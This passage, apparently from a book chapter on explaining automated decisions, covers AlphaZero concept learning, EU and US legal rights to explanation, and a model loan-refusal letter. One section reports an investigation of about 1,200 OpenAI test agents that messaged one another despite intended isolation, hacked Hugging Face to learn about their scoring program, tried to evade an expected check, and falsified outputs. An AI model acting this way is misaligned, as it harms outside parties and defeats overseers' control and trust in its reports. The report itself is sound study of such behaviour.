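The Tempe investigators could read the log partly because the system sorted objects into categories that people also use. A system that teaches itself may rely on ideas that people have no words for. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself, without human supervision, and became better than any human player.

In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) developed a method to extract new chess concepts from AlphaZero and tested whether people could learn them. They illustrated each concept with *prototypes*, positions in which the concept matters for finding the right move. Four top grandmasters got better at solving such positions. Schut and colleagues conclude that AlphaZero may contain chess knowledge that people don't yet have but can grasp.

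This is a stricter test than asking players whether an explanation makes sense, because a player has to find the move. It also shows a kind of understanding the Tempe log could not provide, since a grandmaster who has learned a concept can use it in the next game. But results from four players show only that this learning is possible. The four were also among the people best equipped to learn from a chess program, and solving chosen positions is easier than noticing during a game that a concept applies.

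Chess also lacks much of what makes a road complex. Both players see the whole board, the rules never change, and a teacher can return to any position as often as a pupil likes. Chess does have delayed effects and an opponent, so the result is relevant to those two difficulties, but it doesn't show whether a safety driver could learn useful concepts from a driving system.

### What were 1,200 agents trying to achieve?

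Automated decisions are even harder to explain when many systems act at once and respond to each other. In July 2026, language-model agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI did not learn of the breach until a week later.

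In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) tried to find out why the agents had carried out the attack. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, worked with them under contract. They spent six days at OpenAI. The company had meant to isolate the agents from each other, but about 1,200 of them had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack.

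Wijk and colleagues had these messages and about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' chains of thought, many of them millions of tokens long. If the transcripts averaged 2 million tokens, one person reading full time would need about 65 years to read them all. The team therefore gave most of the analysis to other AI agents, using roughly $400,000 worth of computing that OpenAI provided for free.

To study motives, they took 100 agents that joined the attack in the hour with the most new participants. An AI system labelled the reasons in each transcript and could give one transcript several labels.

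| Reason found in the transcript | Agents (of 100) |
|---|---|
| Information about the program that would score their task, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to their task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Exploring whatever was there | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the software they were supposed to test | 25 |
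| Helping other agents | 21 |

When asked for each agent's main motive, the system named the scoring program for about 60 agents and solutions or records for about 30. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the attack seemed mainly aimed at learning how the scoring program worked, rather than stealing answers. Many agents had received tasks that were impossible to solve as instructed, so they shared an interest in getting a passing score some other way.

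Many agents also expected the scoring program to check *how* they had solved the task, and they put great effort into evading this check. As far as Wijk and colleagues know, OpenAI had never implemented one. Someone who knew only the real environment could not have understood the agents' effort, because the reason for it was their prediction.

An agent's transcript also doesn't always contain the whole reason for what the agent did. If another agent assigned the task, part of the reason is in that agent's transcript, or in a message from a third. Wijk and colleagues therefore traced messages back to the agents that had written and read them. Even then, some reasons remained vague, because agents often had no clear account of how the attack would help them and carried on in case they found something useful.

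Wijk and colleagues did not have time to inspect the labels in detail, but even if many were wrong, most of the 100 agents would still have shown interest in the scoring program. The split between main motives is much less certain, because an agent that looked for records of other attempts might have wanted either answers or clues about scoring. The sample also came from a single hour, so it is weaker evidence about the agents that started the attack. The labels describe written reasoning, which can leave out things that influenced a model.

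The records also had gaps. Wijk and colleagues estimate that they had just over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the main message board, and they had to reconstruct the times of most actions. At least 96 transcripts contained some outputs that agents had falsified, apparently as small tests. OpenAI had deactivated the main model, so the researchers could not rerun it under altered conditions, as an auditor might with a loan application.

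The AI system that did the analysis, GPT-5.6 Sol, was another weak point. The same model had run about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack. It overlooked a large amount of data for an early chart, and one of its agents reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. It also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reviewing, and once failed to make clear that an act was plainly malicious. Wijk and colleagues noticed no deliberate deception in its analysis but could not rule it out.

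OpenAI and the investigators agreed on the questions in advance. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, though the investigators state that, except where noted, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. A reader's comment on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* objected to these terms and called for access and editorial independence like the NTSB's. The agreed questions covered what the agents did and the reasoning they wrote down, but not how training had produced models that would behave this way.

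## What explanation does the law require?

A lender may explain a refusal out of courtesy or in the hope of fewer complaints, but applicants who have a right to an explanation can insist on one. The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh argued in *The Right to Explanation* (2022) that people have a moral right to an explanation, whatever the law says. She bases this right on an interest in *informed self-advocacy*, the ability to argue one's case to decision-makers and pursue one's own aims within an institution. This interest matters most in institutions that have power over people who can't easily leave.

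People need to know the reasons for a decision so that they can challenge it and plan ahead. Our loan applicant has to know that her file records a debt of 12,000 before she can object that she has repaid 3,000 of it. If the file were right, she would still need to know that debt affects the decision, so that she could choose whether to pay it down or save for a deposit. Vredenburgh concludes that institutions owe people both a *causal* explanation of which facts led to the outcome and a *normative* explanation of which rule the institution applied and what justifies it. She thinks the burden of providing them is tolerable.

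Brett Karlan and Henrik Kugelberg disagree, arguing in *No Right to an Explanation* that in most cases, and for most kinds of explanation, people have no such right. There are other ways to protect applicants, such as having auditors test every lending model. But an auditor who finds that a model is accurate on average won't discover that this applicant has repaid 3,000. Only the applicant knows that, and she can use it only if someone tells her that the figure mattered. Vredenburgh's argument seems right, at least for errors of this kind.

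### A phone contract for ten euros a month

The leading European judgment on the subject arose after a mobile phone operator in Austria refused a woman, known in the case as CK, a contract that would have cost ten euros a month. An automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her as not creditworthy. The agency's explanation contradicted that decision: it told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting", and sent her a score that suggested very good credit.

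The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to explain itself, and in October 2019 a federal court found that it had not said enough. CK had won, but the city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, refused to do so. It said the agency had met its obligations, although the agency had told her nothing more since the ruling. She sued again, and a Vienna court asked an expert what a sufficient answer would contain. The expert listed four things:

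- the personal data that went into each factor, such as her date of birth and address;
- the mathematical formula behind the score;
- the value she received for each factor;
- the intervals within which different data receive the same value.

The expert also wanted the agency to list the scores it had produced with the same formula in the six months before and after hers, so she could check whether the formula was the real one.

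The Vienna court then asked the EU's highest court what the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the main European privacy law, requires. Article 15 of the GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. The words "right to obtain an explanation" appear only in the preamble, which guides interpretation but creates no rights of its own. Scholars had argued for years about whether the GDPR gave people a right to an explanation, and France and Hungary had written one into their national laws.

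The Court of Justice settled the question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), ruling that people have a right to an explanation of how the decision-making mechanism worked and of its result. The organisation must explain the "procedure and principles actually applied" to a person's data in a way that lets them understand which of their data the mechanism used. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. Even if the calculation is complicated, the organisation must explain it.

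The Court derived all this from the purpose of the right. The GDPR lets people contest a fully automated decision, and they can hardly do so without understanding the reasons for it. This reasoning is close to Vredenburgh's backward-looking argument.

The word "actually" makes faithfulness a legal requirement. A letter that gives a clear and believable reason would fail if the model did not use that reason. The Court's objection to formulas concerns *complex* ones. The loan scorecard has only three facts, a starting value and a threshold, so a lender could probably satisfy the judgment by sending the applicant the table with a few words of explanation. The expert's four items would amount to nearly the same thing. For a model with thousands of decision trees, those four items would fill a book and would not help the applicant understand the decision.

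The Court also suggested a shorter answer that the Vienna court could find sufficient, which is to tell CK how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. This is a counterfactual explanation, which Wachter and colleagues had proposed for this purpose in 2017. But one counterfactual may not satisfy the rest of the judgment. "You would have got the loan with debts of 10,000 or less" doesn't tell our applicant that the lender also used her income and her payment record. A safer reading is that the lender should describe the effect of changing *each* fact it used, which takes three sentences for the scorecard.

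### Who gets to see a trade secret?

Dun & Bradstreet had argued that trade secrecy allowed it to say no more. Austrian law supported the company, because it generally denied people access to their data if this would reveal a business secret. The Court of Justice ruled that a country can't decide the matter in advance. An organisation that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret, or personal data about other people, has to give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see.

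This seems a sensible compromise, because the official who decides has seen the secret. Under the old rule, a company could in effect judge its own claim. But the applicant depends on somebody else to check that the explanation matches the model, and that person needs the technical skill to do so. The Vienna court had asked whether CK must be able to verify the explanation herself. The judgment confirms that she can check her personal data, but doesn't require that she receive enough to reconstruct the score. The expert's list of other people's scores would have to go to the court first.

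CK's case also shows how slow this protection can be. More than five years passed between her first victory and the European ruling, longer than most people would pursue a dispute over a ten-euro phone contract. The case then went back to Vienna for a decision on what the agency had to tell her.

### When is a score a decision?

The right to an explanation covers decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects. Credit agencies argued that it did not apply to them because they only calculated a score and the bank made the decision. The bank, however, could not explain a score that the agency had calculated.

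The Court of Justice closed this gap in December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency. A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving her SCHUFA score. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in general terms, but kept the weights secret. The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. The agency then has to explain the score, which makes sense because it knows the weights.

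Lenders, agencies and courts can still disagree about what counts as "strongly". If a bank refuses nearly everyone below a certain score, the score determines the outcome. If a loan officer uses it as one of several considerations and often departs from it, the bank can argue that a person made the decision. The experiments on advice suggest that asking the officer is a poor way to tell these cases apart, because people may believe they are judging independently while mostly following the system. A record of how often officers overrule the score would be better evidence.

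### Three European rights

Two newer laws apply even when the decision is not fully automated. The EU's new Consumer Credit Directive covers loans, and the AI Act covers a list of sensitive uses, including hiring, education and access to essential services. Leaseurope, the European leasing industry's association, notes that the list includes systems that assess people's creditworthiness, except those that detect fraud.

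| | GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18 | AI Act, Article 86 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which decisions | Fully automated ones with legal or similarly significant effects | Credit assessments that involve automated processing of personal data | Those based on the output of a listed high-risk system, with legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to health, safety or fundamental rights |
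| Who must explain | The organisation that decides, or the agency whose score decides | The lender | The organisation that uses the system |
| What they must explain | The procedure and principles actually applied, and which data they used | The assessment, including the logic and risks of the processing and its effect on the decision | The role of the system in the procedure, and the main elements of the decision |
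| From when | May 2018 | 20 November 2026 | 2 August 2026, subject to the doubts below |

Suppose a loan officer reads our applicant's file, looks at her score of 25, thinks for ten minutes and refuses the loan. The GDPR right may not apply, because a person made the decision. The Consumer Credit Directive does apply, because the assessment involved automated processing. It also entitles her to give her point of view and to have the lender review the decision. The directive takes effect through national laws, so the details will vary between countries.

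Article 86 requires an explanation of the whole decision, including how much the system contributed and what the officer added. The GDPR doesn't clearly require this. According to the consolidated text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, the article applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right, so it will add little to the credit directive for consumer loans. It matters more for someone whose job application a recruiter rejected after software had ranked it low. The credit directive gives this person no claim, and the GDPR gives only a weak one if the recruiter really made the decision.

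The AI Act also covers only "AI systems", and its preamble excludes systems that only follow rules written by people. If the lender's managers had set the points on the scorecard themselves, Article 86 might not apply. The GDPR doesn't make this distinction, because its test is only whether the processing was automated.

### Does Article 86 apply yet?

In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through a law known as the Digital Omnibus, which postponed many of the rules on high-risk systems but not Article 86. The amended text in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application* keeps 2 August 2026 as the general starting date and lists exceptions. One is Chapter III, sections 1 to 3, which now starts to apply on 2 December 2027 for systems on the sensitive list. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, among the remedies, and no exception mentions it. It therefore started to apply on 2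 August 2026, the date that the Sozialministerium (2025), Austria's social affairs ministry, had given consumers before the amendment.

But Article 86 covers decisions based on a *high-risk* system, and the rule that classifies systems as high-risk is in section 1 of Chapter III. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* confirms that the classification rules do not apply until December 2027 either. A lender could argue that until then no system legally counts as high-risk, so Article 86 has nothing to apply to.

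An applicant could reply that Article 86 refers to the list in Annex III, which anyone can read, and that the legislature chose exactly which sections to postpone. The reasons for the delay also support her. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) cites missing technical standards and countries' delays in setting up national authorities. A company can tell an applicant why it rejected her without the standards it needs to certify a system. The applicant's reading seems the better one, though a court could reasonably adopt the other.

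Another amendment could limit the right for much longer. According to the text reprinted in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the act applies to operators of high-risk systems that were on the market before the postponed date only if the systems' design changes significantly afterwards. Taken literally, this limit also covers Article 86. An employer that installs ranking software in 2026 and never changes its design might owe applicants no explanation under the act, even in 2030. According to the Official Journal of the European Union, the exemption also covers further copies of the same type and model. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. It is unclear whether retraining a model on new data would count as a significant design change.

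Until courts resolve these questions, a person who wants an explanation of a fully automated decision would do better to rely on the GDPR, which doesn't depend on these dates.

### Notices in the United States and Britain

American law requires less detail but covers more refused borrowers. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing regulation, lenders must give the specific principal reasons for refusing credit, or tell applicants that they can ask for them. Lenders must provide this *adverse-action notice* whether software or a person made the decision. They can't just say that the applicant's score was too low. A lender that used a credit report must also name the bureau that supplied it, and the applicant can get a free copy and dispute errors. Such a notice would have helped Terry Fischl, whose refusal letter gave him no reason to check his credit report.

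The reasons can be very short. According to the official commentary on the regulation, listing more than four is unlikely to help, and lenders need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. A notice may say "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". Under the old points for residence, an applicant given that reason would have to guess whether to move or stay. Our applicant's notice might list only "amount of debt" and "late payment". She would learn what to check in her file, but not that correcting the debt alone would get her the loan.

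Some American states have gone further. California's rules on automated decision-making let people ask about the logic of a system that replaces human judgement in significant decisions, and about the result it produced for them. Businesses that already use such systems have until 1 January 2027 to comply. The rules exempt trade secrets. They also will not cover many loans, because California's privacy law excludes much of the data that banks and credit bureaus handle under federal law. Colorado's AI act, as passed in 2024, required organisations to state the principal reasons for an adverse decision and how far the AI system had contributed to it, and to let people correct wrong data and appeal. In August 2025 legislators postponed the act to June 2026, and it may have changed since.

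The United Kingdom kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but relaxed its rules on automated decisions in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Organisations may now make most such decisions without showing that a contract, a law or the person's consent permits them, though restrictions remain for sensitive data such as health records. They must still tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and ask for a human to intervene. These safeguards apply if there was "no meaningful human involvement", which should stop companies from avoiding them by having an employee click "confirm". British courts may take the Dun & Bradstreet judgment into account, but it doesn't bind them.

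### Do the usual methods meet the legal standard?

Lawyers and computer scientists often mean different things by "explanation", so it is useful to show lawyers what the software produces. *The explanation dialogues* (State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues, 2025) did this with experts on law and AI. The researchers invented a bank that uses an opaque model to decide on credit applications, and explained its decisions with several methods, including SHAP values and contrastive explanations, which show similar applicants who got a different result. Nine experts completed a questionnaire, and the researchers also held six interviews.

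The experts found the explanations hard to understand and thought they lacked information. State and colleagues could not say that any method complied with the GDPR. The experts judged compliance largely by whether an explanation would help people exercise their rights. The Court of Justice reasoned the same way. The study had too few participants to show how legal experts in general would judge these methods. But a refused applicant will probably not find a chart "concise and intelligible" if people who work on AI and law struggle with it.

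Even a correct attribution can fail the legal test. SHAP values that compare our applicant with the average applicant rank the late payment first, so a letter based on them would lead her to dispute that payment, even though doing so can't get her the loan. The legal right is meant to let her contest the decision effectively, so the lender would do better to give her a counterfactual, or at least to say whom it compared her with.

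In *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?* (2024), Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues reviewed product safety and liability law as well as data protection, along with the duty of company directors to check whether advice is plausible before they follow it. They found that each area requires explanations with different properties, and that existing methods don't fully meet the requirements of any area. The main weaknesses were that nobody could be sure the explanations were correct, and that the methods gave poor estimates of their own reliability.

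A director who checks a system's advice needs to know how confident the system is and whether it has worked in similar cases. A court that hears a claim about a defective product wants to know which component failed, as the investigators in Tempe did. Neither would learn much from the sentence that helps our applicant. A company that uses one explanation tool for every legal purpose is therefore likely to break at least one of these rules.

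### Explaining a decision and justifying it

An explanation can meet every requirement so far and still describe an unlawful decision. Suppose the lender writes: "We refused you because you live in postcode 1100. With any other postcode, you would have got the loan." This is short, faithful and easy to understand. But the applicant cannot tell from it whether the lender is allowed to use postcodes, since using them could be a way of excluding an ethnic group.

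Górski argued in 2026 that a decision needs a legal justification as well as an explanation. An explanation identifies what produced the decision, so it is wrong if something else did. Justifying the decision means showing that the law permits it because the facts meet the conditions of a valid rule. Judges write justifications, and an appeal court examines whether the stated grounds support the ruling, normally without asking what the judge was thinking.

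For a fully automated refusal in the EU, the lender would first have to show that the GDPR permits the decision because it is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the applicant's explicit consent. It would also need a lawful reason to use each fact, and evidence that the fact is relevant to repayment. For the scorecard, the lender would have to defend the threshold of 10,000 with data on past borrowers, and explain why the threshold bars even people with high incomes and perfect payment records. No method that only examines the model can supply these reasons. The records that Selbst and Barocas want developers to keep, about the alternatives they considered and rejected, would help much more.

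Justification can't replace explanation. A language model that refused an applicant because of her postcode could write a good legal justification based on her debt. If a court checked only whether debt is a valid ground for refusal, it would uphold the decision and miss the discrimination. Courts accept this risk with human judges, but they can have an expert rerun a model with a different postcode to see whether the decision changes.

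Vredenburgh's two kinds of explanation fit this distinction fairly well, since her causal explanation gives the facts behind the outcome and her normative one gives the rule and its justification. European law requires the causal explanation in some detail. It also requires decisions to be lawful, but applicants must ask for most of the justification by complaining to an authority or going to court.

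### What a sufficient notice would say

No authority has approved a model letter for the loan scorecard, but the Dun & Bradstreet judgment and the credit directive suggest what one should contain. Our applicant's could read:

> We have refused your loan application of 3 March. Software made this decision, and no employee reviewed it. It used your income of 34,000, which you gave in your application, and your debts of 12,000 and one late payment in the past year, which came from your credit bureau's report of 3 March. Everyone starts with 50 points and needs at least 50 for a loan. You gained 20 for your income and lost 25 for debts above 10,000 and 20 for the late payment, which left you with 25. You would have got the loan with debts of 10,000 or less, but removing the late payment alone would not have been enough. If any of these facts is wrong, or you disagree with the decision for another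 reason, you can write to us, and an employee who can change the decision will review it. You can also complain to the data protection authority. These rules applied on 3 March, and we may change them before you apply again.

From the second paragraph, she can see that the debt is out of date and the late payment isn't hers. From the fourth, she can see that she should start with the debt, because correcting it would get her the loan by itself. From the third, she would also have learned that a lower income could get her refused again even after she had reduced her debt. An American notice could lawfully omit the third and fourth paragraphs.

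The lender might object that the points are a trade secret. It could offer her the letter without the third paragraph and give the scorecard to the authority, which would decide whether she may see it. She could still contest the debt, but she could no longer predict what would happen if her income fell.

A lender with an opaque model could write most of the same letter. It knows which data the model received, and it can search for counterfactuals. But with 300 facts, it would have to choose which ones to mention, and it could not write an equivalent of the third paragraph that was both true and readable. The Court of Justice did not forbid such models, but it ruled that their complexity does not excuse a lender from explaining its decisions. A lender that can't describe the principles its model actually applied therefore takes a legal risk that a lender with a scorecard avoids.
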